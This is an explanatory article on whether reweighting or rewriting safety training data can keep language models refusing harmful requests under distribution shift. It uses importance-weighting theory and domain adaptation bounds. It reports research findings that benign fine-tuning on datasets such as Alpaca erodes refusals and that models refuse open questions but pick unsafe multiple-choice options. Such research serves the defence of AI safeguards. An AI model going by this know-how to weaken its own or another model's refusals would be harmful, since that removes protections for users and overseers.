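# Matching safety training data to the inputs a model will meet: what domain adaptation theory predicts

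## Why can safety training fail on inputs that differ from the training examples?

A large language model is a program that responds to a prompt by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train such models, largely with examples, to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware or planning a robbery. Any collection of examples covers some kinds of requests and some phrasings better than others. Users then send requests unlike those in the examples, and customers retrain the model on their own data. One proposed remedy is to reweight or rewrite the safety examples until they resemble what the model will encounter later. Statisticians have long studied the underlying problem of learning from one population to predict another, and their theory gives some basis for predicting when this remedy should work.

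### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of text, and in doing so learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the conventions of exam papers. This does not make the model helpful or harmless, so developers follow it with post-training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) identified the two most common techniques as instruction tuning, in which the model imitates written responses to sample requests, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the responses that people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. It uses safety data, which pairs each request with the safe response the developer wants, often a refusal.

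Fine-tuning comes later, when a customer or another developer trains the finished model further on a smaller dataset to teach it a task or a house style. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered this service or had announced it. Many people who fine-tune use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) notes that training less than 1% of the parameters is typically enough for large gains on the task.

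Suppose a safety training example contains a user's request for help reading a flatmate's private messages without her noticing, followed by a short reply that declines and suggests talking to her. The same request could also arrive as an exam question: "Which is the best way to read a flatmate's messages unnoticed? (A) Watch her type her passcode. (B) Borrow her phone while she sleeps. (C) Don't; ask her instead." The right response is now the letter C, but learning to open a reply with "I can't help with that" does little to teach a model to choose it.

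Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Fake Alignment*, tested fourteen chat models on safety questions in open-ended and multiple-choice form. Baichuan2-13B answered every open question safely but chose the safe option in only 45% of the multiple-choice versions. MOSS-SFT fell from 95% to 11%, while GPT-3.5-Turbo fell only from 100% to 96%. The models could handle the multiple-choice format, since their average score on 100 school science questions was only about five points lower in that form. The comparison is a little unfair because a model passed a safety question only if it chose correctly under several orderings of the options, a rule that Wang and colleagues describe only for the safety questions.

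In a follow-up that gives stronger evidence, they trained two of the weaker models on the open questions, using the text of the safe option as the answer, until both scored 100% on them. Multiple-choice scores went from 17% to 29% for one model and from 11% to 7% for the other. So a model could reproduce the safe answer to a question and still pick the wrong letter when that answer was one of the options. Wang and colleagues attribute this to "mismatched generalization", the idea that pretraining gives a model abilities in far more formats than its safety data cover. They take the idea from research on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

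### Four collections of prompts

People discussing "matching" safety data can easily confuse four distributions of prompts, each with its own mix of topics, formats and styles.

- **The safety data** are the examples of safe behaviour, such as the declined request about the flatmate's messages.
- **The fine-tuning data** teach the later task and are mostly harmless. Two datasets recur in the experiments: Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with answers, and GSM8K, which holds grade-school mathematics problems. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) gives the fine-tuning data and the safety data separate symbols and separate loss functions, since one set holds behaviour to improve and the other behaviour to preserve.
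- **The deployment inputs** are the requests that arrive in use. The harmful ones among them are what matters for refusals, and nobody has a sample of them before release.
- **The test set** stands in for those harmful requests. Qi and colleagues, for instance, wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited.

A developer can match safety data to the fine-tuning data, to the harmful inputs the model will meet in deployment, or to the test set. The fine-tuning data contain few or no harmful requests, so the safety data can match only their form. For a mathematics tutor, the developer might phrase harmful requests as word problems and pair them with refusals. Matching the harmful deployment inputs is closer to what the developer wants, but it requires predicting what people will ask. Matching the test set will probably raise the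 test score, but the score may then be a less reliable measure of how the model behaves on other inputs.

Researchers also can't be sure how well a test set represents real use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and had one automatic judge grade its responses to several sets of harmful prompts. On SORRY-Bench, the fine-tuned model gave harmful responses much less often than the original model. On 500 plainly malicious prompts from BeaverTails, it gave them more often. A researcher who used only one of these sets would have missed that they support opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning made the model safer.

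### The problem in the theory's terms

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with training on one distribution and performing on another. In *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, Kouw and Loog (2018) formalize it using an input x, a label y and a probability distribution over pairs (x, y). For safety training, x is the prompt and y is either "answer" or "refuse". The labelling rule is the developer's policy on harmful requests, which determines the right label for each prompt. The training examples come from the source distribution p<sub>S</sub>(x, y). Performance matters on the target distribution p<sub>T</sub>(x, y), which here consists of the deployment inputs and the labels that the policy gives them.

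Training searches a class of possible models for one, h, with a low average loss on the source examples. As examples accumulate, that average approaches the expected loss on the source,

R<sub>S</sub>(h) = E<sub>S</sub>[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output. The usual guarantees of learning theory concern the gap between the average and this expectation. They rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which, as Kouw and Loog point out, relates a sample average to the expectation under its own distribution and to no other. The expected loss on the target, R<sub>T</sub>(h), can be anything unless one assumes some relation between the two distributions.

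Suppose every safety example uses plain sentences. Model A refuses harmful requests in both plain and multiple-choice form, while model B refuses them only in plain form. Both have zero error on the source. If 30% of the harmful requests in use are multiple-choice questions, A still makes no errors on harmful requests and B gets 30% of them wrong. A million more plain examples would not distinguish A from B. The theory allows either outcome, because whether training produces A or B depends on factors outside the safety data, such as what the model learned in pretraining and how the training algorithm chooses among solutions that fit equally well.

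The available remedies depend on which part of the distribution has changed. The joint probability factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and Kouw and Loog define the simple kinds of shift by which factor changes.

**Covariate shift** changes p(x), the mix of inputs, but not p(y | x), the labelling rule. Their example is a survey on whether a city is overcrowded. An interviewer who stands on the main square meets mostly people from the crowded centre and hears "yes" too often, although no individual's opinion depends on where the interviewer stands. The flatmate request in exam form is also covariate shift, if choosing option C counts as "refuse". The policy is the same, but the exam wording is rare or absent in the safety data.

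**Label shift**, which Kouw and Loog call prior shift, changes p(y), the proportion of each label, but not p(x | y). Harmful requests look the same as they did in training but are more or less common. Suppose an ambiguous wording appears in 20% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones. If half of the training examples are harmful, a prompt with this wording is harmful 91% of the time, so refusing it is sensible. If only 1% of requests in use are harmful, the figure drops to 9%, and refusing it leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. This problem arises only when the wording leaves the user's purpose unclear. If the policy can determine the label from the prompt alone, p(y | x) stays fixed and label shift is a form of covariate shift.

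Under **concept shift**, the correct label for the same input changes. A chatbot for the general public might decline to state the largest tolerable dose of a sedative, but a hospital that adopts the same model for its nurses wants it to answer. Reweighting the old safety data cannot help, because the old examples carry the wrong label whatever their weight. Kouw and Loog conclude that a model cannot adapt to this kind of change without labelled data from the target. The hospital therefore needs new examples written under its own policy.

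Real deployments can combine all of these. Kouw and Loog warn that learning is then often impossible unless the source and target share some other structure that a method can use.

### What two labels leave out

Reducing a language model's text to "answer" or "refuse" groups some different responses together. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to harmful requests into four categories: refusal, compliance, incoherent text, and deflection, which means giving a lecture or a safe alternative instead of the help requested. Deflection and incoherent text don't fit naturally under either of the two labels.

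Incoherent responses can badly distort safety measurements. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned models on multiple-choice science questions, some of the models began answering safety questions with single letters too. These answers were harmless, but Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked many of them unsafe. For the Qwen-3-4B version that did best on the science questions, it classified responses to 49% of the safety prompts as harmful, up from 27% before fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues interpret high scores like this as a loss of capability that the classifier mislabels as a loss of safety.

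A coherent response can also answer a dangerous question without being harmful, for example by giving general information and a warning. For this reason, compliance was generally higher than harmfulness when the same researchers graded models fine-tuned on Alpaca, using a separate judge for each. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell over five passes through the data while compliance rose overall.

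Cruder refusal detectors also make errors. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". An early version of the scorer missed phrases with curly apostrophes, which inflated one model's harmful-response rate (the share of harmful test requests it answers) several-fold.

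The training loss does not use the two labels. For a safety example with prompt x and reference response y, it is −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y. Giving probability to an equally good refusal with different wording does not lower the loss. *Beyond Average Safety* also proves that a limit on the average deterioration across safety examples still allows a model to get worse on a substantial fraction of them. For example, an average rise in loss of 0.05 could mean no change on 95 prompts out of 100 and a rise of 1.0 on the other five, where the reference refusal would become about 63% less probable.

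### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In October 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that customers who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals without meaning to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, then had GPT-4 score the models' responses to 330 harmful instructions from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, a similar collection, had a somewhat smaller effect on both models. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness, but they did not test these explanations against each other. Mixing safety data into the fine-tuning data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

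Three years later the effect persists in newer models, but it depends heavily on the data. Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Alpaca caused a rise this large in all 21 of its LoRA runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed refusal rates by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics dataset, GSM8K, raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Repeating a run with a different random seed also changed compliance by up to 26 points.

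Other recent measurements vary widely. Paramkusham adapted models of one to three billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance and found an average rise of only 3.3 points in the safety-trained ones. Much of that data was multiple-choice and short-answer questions, which would fit the pattern in Cao and colleagues' results. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn and saw its safety score fall from 91.4 to 43.6, though that score also covers truthfulness and social bias. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produce surprising variance in safety results, so small differences between studies deserve little weight.

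These experiments fit the theory less neatly than the multiple-choice failures do. Qi and colleagues, like Cao and colleagues, gave a model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, so the rise came from the change in training, not from a change in the test inputs. The terms "source" and "target" still apply if the fine-tuning data counts as part of the source. In that data, nearly every label is "answer" and harmful prompts rarely occur. Those labels are correct under the policy, so the labelling rule has not shifted. But the textbook theory treats the training set as a single pool, so it does not account for the model learning refusals first and the harmless tasks afterwards.

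For each original model, Cao and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. The separation shrank a few tokens later, just before the model begins its answer, and it shrank most where refusals had weakened most. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, and the probe was less accurate on requests from other sources. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the forgetting account, in which fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. The fine-tuned models still had the information needed to apply the policy,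 but they used it less when beginning their answers.

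## When can reweighting the existing safety data correct the mismatch?

When a developer expects many exam-style requests but the safety data consist almost entirely of plain sentences, the easiest response is to keep the same examples and give the few exam-style refusals a large weight in the training loss and the rest a small one. Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposed it as a correction for covariate shift, and later work established fairly precisely what it can fix and what drawbacks it has. Importance weighting suits the multiple-choice failures better than the loss of refusals after harmless fine-tuning, because the theory assumes a single pool of training data.

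### Why weighting gives the right average

Let Q(x) be the probability of an input x under the source distribution and P(x) its probability under the target. The importance weight is w(x) = P(x)/Q(x). Write L(x) for the loss of a model h on x, given the response that the labelling rule prescribes. The expected weighted loss on the source is then

E<sub>Q</sub>[w(x) L(x)] = Σ Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · L(x) = Σ P(x) L(x) = R<sub>T</sub>(h).

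Q cancels, leaving the expected loss on the target. The weighted average loss over the training examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target loss, even though every example came from the source. Given the weights, the developer needs no labelled examples from the target.

Suppose exam-style requests make up 1% of the safety data and 50% of the target. Each exam-style example gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each plain one gets 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. A model that refuses every plain request and mishandles every exam-style one has a 1% error rate on the safety data. Its weighted error rate is 0.01 × 50 = 50%, the same as its true error rate on the target.

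The derivation needs two conditions. First, the labelling rule must be the same in both distributions, because the same L(x) appears on both sides. This rules out concept shift, as in the hospital example. Second, the distributions must overlap, so that every input possible under the target is also possible under the source. Where Q(x) is zero, the cancellation fails and the input drops out of the sum. With no exam-style examples, the model above would have a weighted error of zero and a true error of 50%, and no choice of weights could reveal the difference.

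For text, the size of the weights matters more in practice than whether overlap holds in theory. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a language model gives every possible response some positive probability, so the outputs of any two such models overlap. One could argue the same for prompts, since almost any string might eventually appear. But if exam-style requests appear once in ten million examples, a set of 5,000 will almost certainly contain none.

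### What the weights cost

An estimate can be right on average and still be very noisy. In the example, half of the weighted loss comes from 50 of the 5,000 examples, so a few unusual ones among them can change the result a lot.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, trace this noise to the mean of the squared weights. Under the source, the weights themselves average 1, and their squares average

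E<sub>Q</sub>[w²] = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) = d<sub>2</sub>(P‖Q).

Here d<sub>2</sub> is 2 raised to the power of the second-order Rényi divergence, which measures, in bits, how far P is from Q. When P and Q are identical, d<sub>2</sub> equals 1. The variance of the weights is d<sub>2</sub> − 1.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples whose average loss would have the same variance as the weighted average. If the losses all have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σw²/(Σw)², and a plain average of k examples has variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives k = (Σw)²/Σw², which is about n/d<sub>2</sub> for n examples. In the running example, d<sub>2</sub> is 0.01 × 50² + 0.99 × 0.505² = 25.25, so the effective sample size is 5,000/25.25, or about 198. The table gives the effective sample size for other amounts of exam-style data, with 5,000 examples in total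 and a target that is half exam-style.

| Exam-style share of the safety data | Exam-style examples | Weight on each | d<sub>2</sub> | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 5 | 2.78 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 50 | 50 | 25.25 | 198 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 250.25 | 20 |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | infinite | none |

Even 198 overstates how much data the developer has for exam-style requests, because it measures precision over the whole target. The developer still has only 50 examples of those requests, and weighting them more heavily increases their influence on training without adding information.

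Cortes and colleagues turn the same quantity into a guarantee. Take one fixed model, a loss between 0 and 1, and weights no larger than M. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ R̂<sub>w</sub>(h) + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 d<sub>2</sub> ln(1/δ)/n),

where R̂<sub>w</sub> is the weighted average loss on the training examples. For the running example with δ = 0.05, the true target error could exceed the weighted estimate by about 19 percentage points. Without any shift the figure would be 3.5 points.

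Training also selects h from a class of models, and if that class is finite, the logarithm of its size is added to ln(1/δ) in both terms. For a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, that logarithm is about 11 billion, so the bound is too loose to give a useful number for a real language model. The bound still implies that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d<sub>2</sub>.

Cortes and colleagues also give a lower bound, which shows that the growth isn't just a product of a loose proof. The bound assumes that the class contains a model that is wrong on every input and that the largest weight is not too big for the sample. Then, with some fixed (and very small) probability, the weighted loss of at least one model in the class differs from its true loss by at least √((d<sub>2</sub> − 1)/4n). In the running example, this is 3.5 points.

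### Narrow sources and broad targets

In practice, weights often have no upper limit. Shalizi (2012), in *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, gives the example of two bell curves with the same spread and centres only 0.05 apart. They look almost identical, but the ratio between them grows without bound in one tail. The large weights do little harm because points that far into the tail are very rare under both curves, and d<sub>2</sub> is only about 1.0025. For such cases, Cortes and colleagues prove a second guarantee that requires only a finite d<sub>2</sub>. Its error term shrinks a little more slowly, as n<sup>−3/8</sup> instead of n<sup>−1/2</sup>.

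But d<sub>2</sub> can be infinite too. For a Gaussian target P and a Gaussian source Q with standard deviations σ<sub>P</sub> and σ<sub>Q</sub>, the tails of P²/Q behave like exp(−x²/σ<sub>P</sub>² + x²/(2σ<sub>Q</sub>²)). So d<sub>2</sub> is finite only if σ<sub>Q</sub> is greater than σ<sub>P</sub>/√2, or about 0.71 of the target's standard deviation.

Cortes and colleagues simulated both sides of that threshold using linear classifiers on two-dimensional points, with the source and target each a mixture of two Gaussians. When the source's standard deviation was 0.75 of the target's, the classifier learned quickly with weighted training. At 0.3, the error averaged close to 50% over 40 runs even with 5,000 training points, and varied a lot from run to run, because the few source points that fell far out received huge weights and largely determined the outcome.

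I would not apply the 0.71 threshold to prompts, because nobody knows the "standard deviation" of harmful requests. But the asymmetry should still hold.

Suppose the safety data has 500 examples in each of ten formats and the target uses only one of them. Each matching example gets a weight of 10, d<sub>2</sub> is 10, and the effective sample size is 500, which is the full number of relevant examples. If the safety data has only one format and the target uses all ten, overlap fails and weighting cannot help with the other nine. A developer can therefore reweight a broad collection of refusals for a narrow product such as a mathematics tutor, but not a narrow collection for a product used by the general public.

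### Where the weights come from

So far we have assumed that the weights are known, as Shalizi does. A developer who doesn't know them must estimate them from a sample of target inputs, which need no labels.

Estimating the two densities separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, because estimating a density is hard in itself (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007, *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*). Most methods therefore estimate the ratio directly. Kernel mean matching describes each input by a large set of features, then looks for weights that make the weighted average of those features over the source sample equal their plain average over the target sample.

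Another method trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If c(x) is its estimate of the probability that x came from the target sample, then

w(x) = (n<sub>S</sub>/n<sub>T</sub>) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)),

where n<sub>S</sub> and n<sub>T</sub> are the sizes of the two samples. (The accuracy of such a classifier also serves as a measure of distance between the samples.) With samples of equal size, a probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a probability of 0.99 gives 99. A tiny error in the classifier's confidence can thus double the influence of an example.

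For safety data, finding a target sample is the harder problem. A developer who lacks the harmful deployment inputs may use the fine-tuning data instead, but a classifier trained to tell harmful requests from mathematics problems will probably just learn to detect harm. It would then give almost every safety example a weight near zero and give the largest weights to the requests that look most innocent. Training would concentrate on borderline refusals, which might well increase over-refusal. The developer could restrict the classifier to features of form, such as length, layout and the presence of answer options, but would then have to assume that nothing else differs.

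*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) learns a compact representation of the inputs and computes the weights from it to make them more reliable. If the representation keeps all the information relevant to the label, the density ratio is easier to estimate and the weights vary less. The method had the highest average target accuracy of four variants across six datasets.

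Whether a request should be refused doesn't depend on its format, so a representation that captures only harmfulness would meet the condition. Weights computed from it would ignore format. That is fine if the final model sees only this representation, but a language model reads the whole prompt and can still behave differently when the format changes.

*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2026) adds a pilot model that predicts the labels of target inputs. Plain weighting is very sensitive to errors in the estimated ratio. With the pilot, the leading error term is the product of the ratio's error and the pilot's error, so a good estimate of one can make up for a mediocre estimate of the other. The proof covers regression with squared error and assumes the model class contains the true function. A harmfulness classifier could serve as the pilot for refusals, but a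 developer who trusts that classifier on exam-style prompts could also use it to label new training examples.

Ackermann and colleagues study a case where the weights do not have to be estimated. Developers train a language model to raise its score from a reward model, which rates responses roughly as people would. As training proceeds, the responses become less like those the reward model learned from. The weight for each response is its probability under the current language model divided by its probability under the old one, and both can be computed directly. Retraining the reward model with these weights, without new labels, improved the final language model in summarization and chatbot experiments. Weights for user prompts cannot be calculated this way, because no one can look up the probability that the public will send a given request.

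### Clipping large weights

Practitioners often cap large weights to reduce the noise. Capping the weights at 10 in the running example raises the effective sample size from 198 to about 1,440. But exam-style requests, which make up 50% of the target, then account for only 17% of the weighted loss, so the less noisy estimate describes a different population from the target.

In the simulation by Cortes and colleagues, capping the weights made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of them, and then it made performance worse. They expect capping to help more when large weights come from estimation error than when they reflect a real difference between the distributions. Grouping weights of similar size and averaging within each group worked better and converged faster than using the exact weights. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) prove in *When is Importance Weighting Correction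 Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that capping can speed up learning if the threshold is well chosen. A gentler alternative, from Shimodaira, is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1.

### Does a flexible model need weights at all?

Shimodaira argued for weighting when the model is too simple to express the true rule. The best straight-line fit to a curve, for example, depends on which part of the curve matters, and weights select that part. If the model class contains the true rule, that rule is the best fit whatever the weights. Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3* that the true model has the lowest expected log loss at every input, so it also has the lowest average loss under any mix of inputs.

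*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) goes further and proves that, for a large set of such problems, no method beats unweighted training by more than a constant factor. Gogolashvili and colleagues show that the older reason for weighting still applies to flexible models that cannot express the rule exactly. In that case, weighted and unweighted training converge to different functions even with unlimited data, at least for kernel ridge regression, the family they study.

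Training without weights may still fail even though a large language model can surely express "refuse harmful requests in any format", because it can also express "refuse them only in plain sentences". The error rate in the 2023 result is proportional to Tr(I<sub>T</sub> I<sub>S</sub><sup>−1</sup>)/n, where I<sub>S</sub> and I<sub>T</sub> measure how much information source and target inputs provide about the model's parameters. This quantity becomes very large if the safety data provide almost no information about the parameters that govern exam-style answers. The theorem therefore guarantees little in the case that worries a developer, and weights cannot supply the missing information either.

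### The dispute over deep networks

A more basic objection to reweighting seemed to emerge in 2019, when Byrd and Lipton found that its effect could fade during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, they trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the classifiers assigned more of the doubtful images to the favoured class. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), this effect had almost disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of labels, about as often as networks that differed only in their random seed (78%), although the 82% figure compares majority votes over nine seeds.

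L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the effect, while dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, and weighting the loss failed to reverse that change.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained why weights eventually stop affecting the boundary learned by a network that can classify every training example correctly. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the model's score favours the correct label. The usual classification losses shrink like e<sup>−m</sup> once m is large. Since 50e<sup>−m</sup> = e<sup>−(m − 3.9)</sup>, giving an example a weight of 50 has the same effect as lowering its margin by 3.9. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep reducing the loss by scaling up its scores,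 so the margins grow without limit and a fixed shift of 3.9 becomes negligible. The classifier approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, whatever the weights.

Convergence is very slow, however. The error falls only as 1/log t after t steps, and the weights affect how fast it falls. Xu and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the weights also help determine the final solution when no boundary separates the data perfectly. Their guarantee for neural networks contains a factor of √(χ² + 1), where χ² is a divergence between target and source. That factor is the square root of d<sub>2</sub>, about 5 in the running example, so the guarantee still weakens as target and source diverge, which is the problem Cortes and colleagues identified.

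Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attribute the problem to the loss function. If the loss shrinks like 1/m in the margin m, rather than exponentially, a weight of 50 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 50, and this effect stays significant however large the margins become. They tested this on photographs of faces, with groups of very unequal size in training and equal size in the test. With the standard cross-entropy loss and a perfect fit to the training data, accuracy was 79.6% without weights and 79.3% with them. With the new loss, weighting raised accuracy from 78.5% to 80.7%, and squaring the weights raised it to 82.7%.

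Their results also point to simpler remedies. Cross-entropy with ordinary weights reached 84.9% when they stopped training early. For the worst-served group, discarding examples from the larger groups raised accuracy from 43.1% to about 72%, though results varied much more between runs. Weighting cross-entropy left accuracy for that group at 43.1%.

Work from 2025 fills in the middle ground. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study the retraining of a network's last layer, where the data often cannot be separated and the number of parameters d is a sizeable fraction δ = d/n of the number of examples. Weights still work there, but the usual ratio is too small. If π is the share of the rarer class and r = (1 − π)/π is the usual weight, the weight that equalizes the two classes' errors is

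r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ).

For π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2 this gives 7 instead of 4. When δ exceeds 2π, no finite weight equalizes the errors. If a format makes up 1% of 5,000 examples, this limit would loosely correspond to 100 trained parameters, and even a small LoRA has far more. But the formula assumes a linear classifier, squared loss and Gaussian features, and a language model may use far fewer effective dimensions than it has parameters, so the 100-parameter figure is only a rough warning that reweighting may fail.

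These papers give conflicting advice. Cortes and colleagues would shrink the largest weights because they add noise. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, and Stromberg and colleagues, would enlarge them because a flexible model otherwise does poorly on the rare group. Neither side's theory fits language models closely enough to settle the disagreement. Most of the experiments also weighted whole classes of images, which is closer to label shift than to a change of format. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo and Truong, 2025) did test covariate shift, but every method scored about 50% on a two-way choice, no better than chance, so we can learn very little from the comparison.

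### Fine-tuning a language model for one epoch

The fading that Byrd and Lipton observed requires a near-perfect fit to the training data and a lot of training. When they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually tune BERT for three or four. A language model that sees its safety data once trains on it for far less time than that. Its loss is also unlikely to approach zero, because a request has many good refusals and the data contain only one of them. This suggests that weights will have an effect, though it is an inference from results on classifiers.

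In experiments on language models, other kinds of weights do change the outcome. *PriFT* (2026) weights individual tokens by how well the pretrained model supports them. After fine-tuning on 10,000 medical exam questions with this scheme, LLaMA-2-7B drifted much less from its pretrained behaviour than under a rival scheme that updates the token weights during training. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) accepts equal weights as the standard choice in statistics but argues that they waste effort on examples the model has already mastered. Neither scheme uses the ratio of target to source probability, so neither paper tests whether importance weighting repairs refusals.

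*DataFlex* (2026) describes a more closely related method, ADAPT, which weights each training example by its similarity to a chosen validation set. In that framework, selecting data means using weights of 0 and 1, and changing the proportions of a mixture means giving each source its own weight. Raising the mixing rate, the share of safety data in a fine-tuning run, is therefore also a form of reweighting. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), an optimized mixture for Llama-3.1-70B raised the share of safety examples from 4.65% to 25.25%.

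Extreme weights also cause problems when training is short. With batches of 16 examples, 85% of the batches in the running example would contain no exam-style request. In a batch with exactly one, that example would carry about 87% of the total weight. Many training recipes limit the size of each update, which would in effect clip the weight again. The developer could instead draw examples in proportion to their weights, but 5,000 draws, nominally one epoch, would then include each of the 50 exam-style examples about 50 times, enough for the model to start memorizing their wording.

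Reweighting therefore looks most promising when the safety data already contain a few hundred varied examples of what the target needs, as in the first row of the table. With only 50, adding examples helps far more than reweighting. If the developer rewrote 1,000 of the plain requests as exam questions, the exam-style share would rise to 21%, the weight on each exam-style example would fall to about 2.4, and the effective sample size would rise from 198 to roughly 3,300. That estimate assumes that the rewritten requests are as varied as real ones and resemble what users will send.

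## What do domain adaptation bounds promise about a model used outside its training distribution?

Importance weighting cannot help when the target contains inputs that the source lacks. Yet models often behave well on such inputs. A model that has learned to refuse requests about burgling houses will probably also refuse one about burgling a boathouse, even though no training example mentions boathouses. A second line of theory covers such cases. Its best-known result, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), bounds a model's error on the target using its error on the source, the difference between the two sets of inputs, and the error of the best single model for both.

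### The bound

Score each response as right or wrong, so that R<sub>S</sub>(h) and R<sub>T</sub>(h) are the shares of source and target prompts that model h gets wrong. Let H be the class of models that training can choose from. For two models h and h′ in H, let R<sub>S</sub>(h, h′) be the share of source prompts on which they give different outputs, and R<sub>T</sub>(h, h′) the same share for target prompts. Neither quantity depends on the correct labels. The divergence is twice the largest gap between them:

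D = 2 · max |R<sub>S</sub>(h, h′) − R<sub>T</sub>(h, h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H.

The joint error λ is the lowest value of R<sub>S</sub>(h) + R<sub>T</sub>(h) that any single model in H reaches. Then, for every h in H,

R<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ R<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½D + λ.

In practice, a developer has only samples. If D̂ is the divergence between m unlabelled source prompts and m unlabelled target prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

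R<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ R<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½D̂ + 4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m) + λ.

Here v is the VC dimension of H, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of prompts that models in H can label in every possible combination. Replacing R<sub>S</sub>(h) with the error on the training examples adds another similar term to the bound.

Unlike importance weighting, the bound allows the labelling rule to change between source and target, because λ accounts for the difference. Inputs missing from the source matter only if models in H disagree about them. d<sub>2</sub> is infinite whenever the target contains something the source lacks, but D stays small if every model in H that refuses the house burglary request also refuses the boathouse one.

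The inequality also holds for every model in H, however it was trained, so it still applies after a customer fine-tunes a safety-trained model. But when fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, R<sub>S</sub>(h) rises, and the bound guarantees little even if the target distribution matches the safety data exactly.

### Why the bound holds

The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model with the lowest combined error, so that λ = R<sub>S</sub>(h*) + R<sub>T</sub>(h*).

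1. If h gets a target prompt wrong, then either h* gets it wrong too or the two models differ on it. So R<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ R<sub>T</sub>(h*) + R<sub>T</sub>(h, h*).
2. By the definition of D, the two models cannot differ much more often on the target than on the source. So R<sub>T</sub>(h, h*) ≤ R<sub>S</sub>(h, h*) + ½D.
3. If the two models differ on a source prompt, at least one of them is wrong. So R<sub>S</sub>(h, h*) ≤ R<sub>S</sub>(h) + R<sub>S</sub>(h*).

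The bound follows from substituting the third line into the second, and the second into the first. The first and third steps both use the triangle inequality, with the disagreement rate as the distance.

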